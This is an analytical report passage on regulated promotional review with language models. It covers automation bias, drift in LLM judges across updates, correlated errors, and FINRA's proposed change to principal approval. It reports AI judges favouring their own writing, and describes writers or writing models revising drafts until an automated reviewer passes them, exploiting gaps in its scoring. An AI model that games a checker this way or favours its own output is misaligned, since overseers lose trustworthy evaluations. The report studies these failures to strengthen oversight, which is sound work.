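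These results support giving a model more authority when it is better than the people it works with. They don't carry over to omissions in promotions, where the evidence so far suggests that models are weak and a careful person may have more to add. A company would want its reviewers to follow the model on the checks it does well, but not to assume that a promotion passes the other checks because the model flagged nothing.

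People may find it difficult to tell when an AI system is applying the wrong standard. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made decisions with the help of an AI system. Participants were just as likely to follow its advice when it discriminated as when it was programmed to be fair, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). The published accounts do not describe the system as a language model, but the finding matters for any bank that relies on its staff to notice such problems.

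Some professionals have the opposite problem and discount good advice. *Study* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Those who had just written about their weakest professional skill gave much less weight to good AI-supported advice than those who had written about their strengths. The researchers think that auditors who feel threatened by a new emphasis on AI skills become defensive.

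If MLR reviewers reacted in the same way, the arithmetic above, in which they act on every correct flag, would be too favourable. Suppose a fully independent person works with the 74 percent model but dismisses one in five of its correct flags. The share of violations that gets through rises from 8 to about 23 percent, which is worse than the 18 percent for the person who deferred.

People may also defer to a model less at work than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that copying was not a problem,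 but they don't show whether the physicians would have noticed something the chatbot had left out.

### Rare violations and tired attention

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent.

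In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their normal work, so the cancers were not simply too hard to see. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a problem. The two settings also differed in other ways, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists missed more when they believed they were examining real patients.

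Violations occur in about 10 percent of FINRA filings, so they are more common than cancers in screening, but they become rarer among the promotions that a model has read and passed. In the earlier example based on the Capital One model, the rate fell by about half. As models improve, the people who check the passed promotions will find fewer violations and may search less thoroughly, even if they trust the model no more than before. No experiment described here measured how much a fall from 10 to 5 percent affects their search, and reading a brochure is different from scanning an image.

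Discovering an error restores attention, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a few items without errors may be enough for a reviewer to relax. Some companies may respond by planting known violations in the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped only when they resembled the real ones.

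### The Purolea letter

One FDA case shows what deference can look like outside an experiment. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory in October 2025, and the agency sent it warning letter 320-26-58 on 2 April 2026.

According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA said that the firm had to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so was a violation.

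The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter to the firm, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

Purolea's explanation, if true, is a clear example of a firm not checking for problems that a model didn't raise. It could have happened even if every statement in the documents was accurate. The firm assumed there was no requirement because the model hadn't told it about one, much as an MLR reviewer might conclude that a brochure has all its warnings because the model flagged nothing.

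In other respects, the case is weak evidence about promotional review. It concerns manufacturing rules, and the agents were writing documents, not reviewing someone else's. Purolea said it did not know about a basic legal duty, whereas an MLR committee's members have the job of knowing the rules. The firm also had an obvious reason to blame the software. The public letter does not identify the AI product or show what the firm asked it.

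The firm had other problems besides its use of AI. Investigators saw insects and filth in the factory, and the firm had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for checking that drugs meet the rules, had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. A firm this careless might have skipped process validation even if it had not used an AI agent.

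In a letter to Purolea, which had stopped making drugs, the FDA said that if the firm resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced for drug manufacturing. Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, describes the letter as probably the first enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI. The requirement does not specify how to make sure that the person reviews the output properly, and the experiments suggest that oversight often fails at this step.

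### Evidence on the remedies

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the model's. This should help most with omissions, because a reviewer with no flags to follow must decide where to look. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the idea with computer-generated marks on mammograms. People who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw them from the start, without raising more false alarms.

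People who read the material before seeing a model's answer can still abandon a correct answer of their own. The dermatology physicians wrote down their answers before seeing the assistant's, but they abandoned a correct answer on 17 of the 48 occasions when the assistant was wrong. A company could reduce this risk by recording each reviewer's objections before revealing the model's report, and by letting the report add objections but not cancel any.

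Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly and found no significant difference in overall scores. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first did about 9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the model was stronger than the physicians on these cases and the researchers had planted no errors in its advice. The trial therefore mostly measured how well people take good advice. It was not designed to show whether they would find something the model had missed.

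In the same trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's answer 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model had gone first. A company that wants two independent readings therefore has to keep the reviewers' comments out of the model's input, in addition to keeping the model's verdict from the reviewers.

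The main drawback of having people read first is the time it takes. A reviewer who reads every brochure in full before seeing the model's verdict saves no time on the first reading, and this method rules out using a model to decide which items people should read at all. The time lost may be smaller than it seems, since the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews didn't save any either.

Requiring written reasons has less evidence behind it, since none of the experiments above tested it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias and notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with accountability. A requirement to justify each approval might therefore help, though much would depend on what counts as a reason. In the programming experiment, many participants who missed defects stayed busy but ran only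 generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

A reviewer can write "consistent with label, no issues" without reading the promotion, or paste in the model's summary. A record of where each essential warning appears, such as "drowsiness: page 3, beside the dosing instructions", would be harder to fake, because the reviewer has to search for the warning and a colleague can check the entry in seconds. We don't know whether such records would raise detection rates in a medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) committee.

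Among the remedies, showing reviewers the model's explanation has the clearest evidence of risk. The dermatology physicians kept their own correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the assistant's sources supported its wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These ratings were the physicians' own judgments, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the results give a company no reason to expect that citations will keep its reviewers alert.

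*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

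Explanations reduce over-reliance on a model when verifying its output takes little effort compared with doing the task alone, according to the literature summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A list of presence checks with page numbers might meet that condition, because a reviewer can turn to the page and see whether the warning is there. A paragraph on why a brochure has fair balance would not, because the reviewer would have to judge the whole brochure again to verify it.

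Even page numbers can mislead. A reviewer whom the model sent to page 7 of the Alymsys brochure would find infusion reactions in the list and might not check for the missing symptoms. The physicians were misled in the same way, by a wrong conclusion attached to a real source.

Limiting reviewers' workload is a plausible remedy for over-reliance, but it is largely untested. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention. On that account, a reviewer with fewer items should have more attention for each. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent on the repair, so it doesn't show that participants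 would have found more defects if they had spent longer.

Some evidence suggests that giving reviewers more time is not enough. Becker and colleagues report that in earlier research, making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews had no time limit and still looked mostly at the places it had flagged. Capping the number of brochures per reviewer would probably help more if the company also reserved some of the time for brochures that the model had passed, and hid the model's report until the reviewer had finished.

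## How do an automated reviewer's standards drift?

A reviewer's standards drift when what it lets through changes over time without anyone deciding to change the standard. A model that reviews promotions well in January may let through more violations by December. This can happen because the vendor changes the model, regulators change their emphasis while the model stays the same, the model learns from bad examples, or writers learn what it accepts.

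A reviewer can also become stricter over time and start sending back lawful material. Companies are more likely to notice this than growing leniency, because marketing teams complain when their material is flagged but not when it passes.

### The model changes

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. Most questions had far more consistent verdicts, but about a quarter had more than 20 percent in the minority. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so in promotional review, verdicts would probably vary most on borderline material.

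Larger models also judge inconsistently. In one test in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement three times in a row in only 61.3 percent of cases.

A company can reduce this randomness through the model's settings, but the wording of its instructions also affects the verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Compliance review also applies a written rule to a case. The researchers rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators agreed had not changed its meaning. They also reran the original policy to see how many verdicts changed without any rewriting.

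For four small models, the rewrites changed 1.1 to 7.6 percent of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect, 9.1 percent for one model. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a rerun. Irrelevant additions such as version numbers and audit dates also changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of the small models' verdicts.

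A trivial edit can sometimes turn a strict reviewer into a lenient one. In the content moderation tests reported in *Safety-Flag* (2026), models chose between lettered options for "flag" and "do not flag". Swapping the letters raised the miss rate of Google's small Gemma 2 model on one set of questions from 6 to 46 percent. Someone tidying a reviewer's prompt could therefore change the reviewer's standard without knowing it.

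New versions of a model can have larger effects. The table compares how successive versions judged the same material in three studies: *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026).

| Study and material | Old and new version | Change on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Guo, conference papers | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share accepted fell by 52 points |
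| Guo, conference papers | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Share accepted fell by 53 points |
| Zhang and Yang, research proposals | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter by 0.73 standard deviations |
| Zhang and Yang, research proposals | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Sunkavalli, student essays | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | More lenient by 45 points out of 1,000 |
| Sunkavalli, student essays | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Stricter by 133 points out of 1,000 |

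A company cannot assume that a newer model will be stricter or more accurate, or that an update will continue the trend of the last one. Sonnet's grades rose with one update and fell by three times as much with the next. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive upgrades in two model families and found a robust gain in accuracy from only one, between two very small Qwen models.

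Randomness does not explain the shift in Guo's study, because running the same version twice on the main sample of 24 papers changed the accept-or-reject decision for only one to five of them. The shift also persisted when Guo told both versions of Opus that about 30 percent of papers are accepted, with a gap of 79 points between them.

Much of the difference came from the written critiques. After the critiques were rewritten in a common format, the newer Opus listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older one 12. A third model checked these against the papers and found support for 83 percent of the newer version's weaknesses and 87 percent of the older one's, so most of the extra objections had some basis. If a company sends back every brochure that draws an objection, its pass rate could fall sharply after an update, even if the new model's objections are as accurate as the old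 one's.

Reading a model's comments may not reveal that its scores have stopped working. Zhang and Yang found that after an update, Mistral Small gave the same score to 93 percent of the research proposals it reviewed. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the scores.

A company can avoid some of these changes by staying on one version of a model, but that version may not stay available for long. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and one of the models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable before the study ended. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely.

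None of these studies used promotions. They also used overall scores, which can shift more with a reviewer's strictness than a check for whether something is present. A reviewer built from narrow questions might therefore be more stable.

### The rule changes and the model does not

Suppose a drug company built its automated reviewer in early 2025 from examples in FDA letters. The agency had sent only nine untitled letters in the previous two years, so the examples would mostly reflect older concerns. Even if the model and its instructions never changed, the reviewer would have become outdated after the FDA stepped up enforcement that September.

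*Beyond The Fine Print* (Minsk, LaBrie and Gluck, Life Science Leader, June 2026) argues that the FDA has kept the same legal standard but now puts more weight on net impression. *Don’t Stop Me Now* (Arnall Golden Gregory, 2026) likewise finds a change in focus in early 2026 but no new kinds of complaint.

A model that had learned from older FDA letters might well have passed two slogans that the agency later objected to, treating them as ordinary metaphors. An experienced lawyer might have done the same. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the FDA objected to "turn the page" in an advertisement for Sobi's drug Vonjo because it suggested a broad improvement in quality of life that one of the trial's two main measures did not support. The agency also objected to "Live Lighter" in an advertisement for Wegovy, saying the presentation implied that this form of the drug was an advance over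 similar products. The firm considers the reasoning in the Wegovy letter thin and open to challenge.

Models change their verdicts when someone gives them a different rule. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Of 1,000 verdicts across five models, 516 changed, all but one from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. Updating an automated reviewer can therefore be much quicker than retraining a committee, if the company has a new rule to give it.

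The FDA did not publish a new rule on net impression that a company could paste into a prompt, so someone has to read the letters and write an instruction such as "A caveat elsewhere on the page does not correct a misleading headline." The company then has to retest the whole reviewer, because the new instruction may change verdicts on unrelated points.

AGG reports that the FDA has criticised companies for failing to apply its earlier comments on their promotions to later material. Those comments may exist only in a company's private correspondence, so a model will not have them unless someone adds them to its instructions.

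A company may also decide not to follow every letter from the regulator, because flagging every hopeful slogan in response to the Vonjo letter, for example, would stop some lawful advertising. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about that choice. But if the company makes it openly, the change in its standard is deliberate, unlike the drift from the regulator's standard that occurs when a company never updates its reviewer.

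### The examples are wrong

When qualified reviewers miss a violation, the company's archive of past approvals records the promotion as acceptable, and a model trained on that archive can learn the mistake. FINRA staff fault about one in ten approved filings, so these mistakes are not rare.

Training on such an archive can produce a reviewer worse than the people it imitates. Suppose the archive contains 100 brochures with a missing warning, and the committee stopped 40 of them. If nothing in the brochures distinguishes those 40 from the other 60, a model trained to predict the committee's decisions is most accurate when it passes all 100. It then agrees with the committee 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it flagged them all. But it catches none of the missing warnings, while the committee caught 40 percent of them.

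A model trained on a review committee's past decisions may learn to repeat the committee's misses if they follow a pattern. For example, reviewers might catch missing warnings in brochures but overlook them in social media posts. If they caught only 40 percent of the omissions overall, a model that imitated them perfectly would agree with every past decision and also catch only 40 percent. High agreement with past decisions therefore does not show that a model can find violations.

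Retraining can make the problem worse. Once the model decides which brochures pass, its own approvals accumulate in the archive used to train the next version, and the few brochures stopped for an omission become a smaller share of it. This follows from how such training works, but none of the studies described here measured it in promotional review.

Tuning a reviewer on a few carefully checked examples carries a different risk, that it will fit those examples better than it fits human judgement in general. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this happening to a model for grading software quality that its developers had tuned on ten cases. The developers then used 54 expert-graded software projects to test tighter definitions, fixed penalties for known defects and instructions for the model to check its reasoning. None of these raised its accuracy past the level where it had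 stalled. Making the model write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 points, to about 52 percent, without any change to the criteria.

The people who grade the examples may also change their standards as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automated checks for the output of a model asked to extract well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and a tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

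Five of the nine participants added criteria or reinterpreted existing ones after seeing more outputs, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing the model often break this rule, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. One participant sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

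Some of this drift is learning. People often cannot fully state a standard until they see a case that tests it, and an MLR committee might discover a gap in its rules the same way. But changing "every" to "most" because the model keeps failing makes the standard depend on the outputs it is supposed to judge. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions and raises the question of how much they reflect a real change in criteria and how much they are a reaction to the particular outputs people had seen.

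The same thing could happen to reviewers who read dozens of AI-drafted brochures with risk information in small type. They may come to see the layout as normal and label it acceptable. A model trained on their labels would then learn a mix of the old and new standards, unless the company had recorded when the criteria changed and regraded the older examples.

### Writers revise until the checker passes

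Writers usually resubmit a draft that fails review. The best Capital One model missed 26 percent of violations in its test, so a violating draft had a 26 percent chance of passing. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the draft passes at least once is 1 − 0.74², or 45 percent, after two attempts. After four attempts it is 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70 percent, so the company would release most of these violations even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

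A model usually repeats its verdict on an identical draft, which limits what writers gain by resubmitting it. If it always did, the share of violating drafts that pass would stay at 26 percent however often writers resubmitted them. But writers normally revise their drafts before resubmitting, and the model's comments show them what to change.

Those comments are meant to get violations fixed, so the result depends on how writers respond. Suppose writers correct half of the flagged drafts in each round and reword the other half without removing the violation. If each reworded draft again has a 26 percent chance of passing, then of 100 violating drafts, 26 pass in the first round, about 10 in the second and about 4 in the third. About 41 eventually go out with the violation, so the effective detection rate is 59 percent, compared with 74 percent in the test.

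Writers can adapt to the reviewer without intending to deceive anyone. If the model flags the Arbitraer brochure for not mentioning drowsiness, a designer may add "drowsiness" to a list in pale grey type. The brochure then passes the presence check, although patients are hardly better informed. Over many campaigns, a marketing team will learn which phrasings and layouts pass and put them in its templates.

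A writing model can make such revisions far faster than a person can. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), models drafted patents and revised them in response to a model judge. General requests for revision raised the judge's scores at first and then had less effect, while revisions guided by specific questions continued to raise them in every round tested. The researchers caution that higher scores do not establish that a professional would see the same improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a reason for doubt: an automated system that seeks a higher score tends to find it where the judge's scoring differs from the real task, because points are easiest to gain there.

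Zhang and Yang found less cause for concern. They had research proposals revised over six rounds and detected no moderate or large gain specific to the judge guiding the revisions, though they could not rule out a small one. Their judge scored each version without seeing earlier rounds. A company that lets a writing model keep a record of everything the reviewer has accepted would give the model more to exploit.

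### Writing and reviewing with the same model

Many companies will be tempted to use one vendor's models both to write promotions and to review them. The reviewing model may then make the same mistakes as the writing model. For example, the Niktimvo website uses "response" to summarize 59 partial responses. If both models treat that wording as adequate, the reviewing model will approve it when the writing model produces it.

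*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different developers had built them.

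Models also favour text like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Because this compares rankings of the same answers, a model that writes good answers does not look biased just for ranking them highly.

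Precise criteria leave less to taste but do not remove a model's bias toward its own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that software could check, such as whether a text contained any commas. When an output failed a criterion, some models were more than 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. The effect varied widely, and for most models it was not statistically significant on these criteria. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

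The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from another vendor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. They studied pairs of models that judged the same claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

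p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is what both reviewers would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to occur together. In one of their tests, which used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those figures to two reviewers of a promotion.

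| Each reviewer's miss rate | Correlation of errors | Violations both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0 | 6.8% |
| 26% | 0.36 (same family) | 13.7% |
| 26% | 0.26 (different families) | 11.8% |
| 20% | 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% |

Choosing a second reviewer from another model family reduces shared misses by about 2 points, while lowering each reviewer's miss rate from 26 to 20 percent reduces them by about 4. The gain from mixing families was even smaller in the researchers' own data. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, the order reversed, with 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them.

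*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that adding a different kind of automated judge may not catch the first one's errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a system designed specifically for judging.

Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims and note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's writing. Using separate vendors therefore still makes sense, especially as a defence against self-preference, but agreement between two models does not prove that a promotion complies. Human edits to a promotion may weaken self-preference, though none of these studies tested that.

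### Drift among human reviewers

Human reviewers' standards also vary. Across 36,464 papers in Guo's data, one human reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others. The experiments with radiologists and programmers suggest that human reviewers also relax when violations are rare or when the last few items were fine.

Training can make people much more consistent than this. In Sunkavalli's study, the two trained raters who graded each set of English essays differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the models differed from one another by 15 to 33 percent. Part of that gap arises because 11 models would be expected to spread more widely than two people, but after adjusting for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. An MLR committee with written rules and regular discussion of hard cases may be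 closer to the trained raters than to the paper reviewers, though no study described here has measured one.

A committee's standards usually change gradually, as members leave or grow tired, and one reviewer may remain strict while another relaxes. A vendor's update to the model can change the verdict on every promotion in every market overnight.

A model's drift is easier to measure than a human reviewer's. A company can run the same 300 promotions through both versions of the model in an afternoon. People who reread old brochures may recognise them and recall the decision, but neither version of the model retains anything from earlier in the test.

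### Measuring drift

The basic tool for detecting drift is a frozen test set, a collection of promotions already known to be compliant or not, which a company keeps unchanged and runs through the reviewer at intervals. The set should include both compliant promotions and violations. The company should score omissions separately, because a model could get better at checking sources while getting worse at noticing missing warnings.

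The company first needs to run the same version of the reviewer several times to learn how much its verdicts vary. Without that step, Weng and colleagues would have ranked GPT-5.4-mini as the model most sensitive to rewording, even though most of its verdict changes also occurred on reruns with the wording unchanged.

Small tests cannot detect moderate drift. With 50 known violations, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 80 percent could easily score anywhere from 69 to 91 percent by chance. Suppose a company wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 80 to 70 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none. For two independent samples, the number of violations needed in each is approximately:

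(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The middle term measures how much the two results vary by luck, and the last is the square of the fall the company wants to detect. Halving that fall roughly quadruples the sample:

| Fall in detection rate | Known violations needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 |
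| 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |

A frozen set can be smaller when the company runs the same violations through the old and new versions, because only the changed verdicts matter. If the old version alone catches 14 percent of the violations and the new version alone catches 4 percent, the catch rate again falls by 10 points, but about 140 violations are enough to detect the fall.

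Scores on a scale carry more information than passes and fails. Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes by regrading only 20 essays, although detecting the smallest change took about 100. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls before any update. It tests first whether the new version still separates good items from bad, then whether it ranks them in the same order, and finally whether it has only become stricter or more lenient. A company can fix the problem by adjusting the pass mark only in the last case. But their small check understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions put 12.5 percent of the 48 test items on opposite sides of the pass mark, compared with 33 percent of the larger set.

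Some common measures of agreement can hide drift entirely. In Guo's study, the old and new versions of Opus ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates on those papers differed by 44 percentage points. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small Llama model repeated its exact score 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for a Qwen model, but the Llama model's scores were further from those of human raters. A company that tracks agreement between its model and its human reviewers should also track the approval rate of each, since both may become more lenient together.

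A model tested on published FDA cases may have read about them in training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of papers whose outcomes were already public. It named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. The older Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when about five would have been expected. A model that flags the TOBI Podhaler video may likewise be recalling the FDA's letter about it.

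Even a well-made frozen test set mainly detects changes in the model. If the FDA changes its emphasis, the old labels become wrong, and a reviewer that still applies the old standard will keep scoring well. If the labels came from past approvals, the test contains the same mistakes as the training material. A frozen set also lacks any tactics that writers have since learned for getting past the reviewer.

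To detect those kinds of drift, a company also needs recent promotions that experts have judged under current rules without seeing the model's verdict. If 10 percent of drafts break a rule, experts would have to judge about 2,900 drafts per sample to find 290 violations. Few broker-dealers could do that with their own material, since the median firm in FINRA's figures filed eight retail communications in three years.

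## Who answers for an approval that a model made?

If an automated approver releases a misleading advertisement, the firm that used it is responsible. Regulators differ on whether a named person should answer for the approval too. FINRA's rule for US broker-dealers currently requires a named person for most retail material. In July 2026, FINRA proposed relaxing the rule, partly because firms want to use AI for the review.

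### What a principal must approve today

Under Rule 2210, a registered principal must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes two main exceptions. A principal does not have to approve posts in an interactive online forum, such as replies in a live discussion. The requirement also does not cover material that makes no financial or investment recommendation and does not otherwise promote the firm's products or services. An article explaining what a bond is might qualify.

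Firms can supervise this exempt material as they supervise correspondence, which is written messages to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. That gives them more choice over what to check and when, so a model could already be the only reader of the bond article before it goes out.

A model cannot approve other retail material in the principal's place, because FINRA registers individuals, who normally qualify by passing an examination. A principal may read a model's report before deciding, but the approval is still the principal's.

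The forum exception has become hard to apply. FINRA distinguishes static content, which stays up for a long time, from interactive content, which is part of a conversation. A social media post can be both if only its author can edit it but anyone can comment on it. FINRA also doubts that the distinction reflects differences in risk, since a paid influencer may be unqualified or have a conflict of interest whether the content is static or interactive.

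### What FINRA proposes

Under the proposal, each firm would decide which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The firm would set out these categories in written procedures that suit its business, size and structure and are reasonably designed to ensure that the material complies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review and supervision of broker-dealers' communications.

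FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, though they may consider others:

1. How complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or its representative knows it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to contribute and people who endorse or approve the content.
3. Whether it makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes a product or service of the firm.
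4. Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party.
5. Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or individual.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the method of distribution.
8. Any history of problems that the firm or a regulator has found with particular products, services or methods.

A firm might require a principal to approve every advertisement that quotes a fund's returns, but let short posts built from an approved template go out without that approval. It would then have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor compliance and follow up to make sure that staff obey the procedures. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out the procedures and give it to FINRA on request. A firm that prefers the present system could continue to have a principal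 approve everything.

The content standards would not change, and the firm would remain fully responsible for meeting them. A principal would still review retail research reports before use.

FINRA also intends to keep the requirement that a principal approve a communication before the firm files it. Firms must generally file fund advertisements within 10 business days of first use. Under the proposal, a firm could publish such an advertisement after only a model had reviewed it, but a principal would still have to approve it before filing. That approval might come after two weeks of public use.

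A misleading advertisement could run for about five weeks before FINRA staff replied, if the firm filed it on the last permitted day and the staff took 15 business days, their 2025 average. That can already happen, but today a principal reads the advertisement before it runs.

FINRA expects no "material loss of investor protections" from relaxing principal approval, although it accepts that some communications may receive less oversight. The same proposal would let firms file their own rankings of funds after first use instead of before. FINRA is more direct about that risk, acknowledging that more investors might act on misleading information before anyone corrects it.

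FINRA considers that risk small because 13 percent of these filings broke a rule, compared with 24 percent of all material filed before use. But new firms' poor results raise the 24 percent figure, and only 10 percent of material filed after use, the group these rankings would join, broke a rule.

### Why AI strains the approval rule

One reason FINRA gives for the change is that AI can produce material quickly and in large volumes. If a firm's model wrote 10,000 personalised market updates in a week and one principal had to approve them all, the principal would have about 14 seconds for each in a 40-hour week. The principal might first have to work out which rule applies, since that depends on how many people receive an update and whether it promotes anything.

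FINRA also reports that commenters and others consider mandatory approval by a principal "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve retail communications. They see little value in making a person repeat the work if a model has already checked an advertisement against every rule. Their argument assumes that the model is accurate, which is doubtful when the problem is something the advertisement omits. A firm with a weak model needs someone to read the advertisement independently, and a principal who defers to the model may add little.

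FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. For AI-generated material, it suggests considering eight factors, including the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. None of these is the detection rate of whatever checks a communication before release, so a firm could follow the list closely and still not know how many violations its automated reviewer misses.

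The proposal does not expressly authorise automated approvers, but where a firm does not require a principal's prior approval, it appears to leave room for the firm to release material once a model passes it. FINRA asked firms how they use AI to "generate, supervise, review or approve" communications and how they supervise the AI, so it was still gathering information about current practice when it made the proposal.

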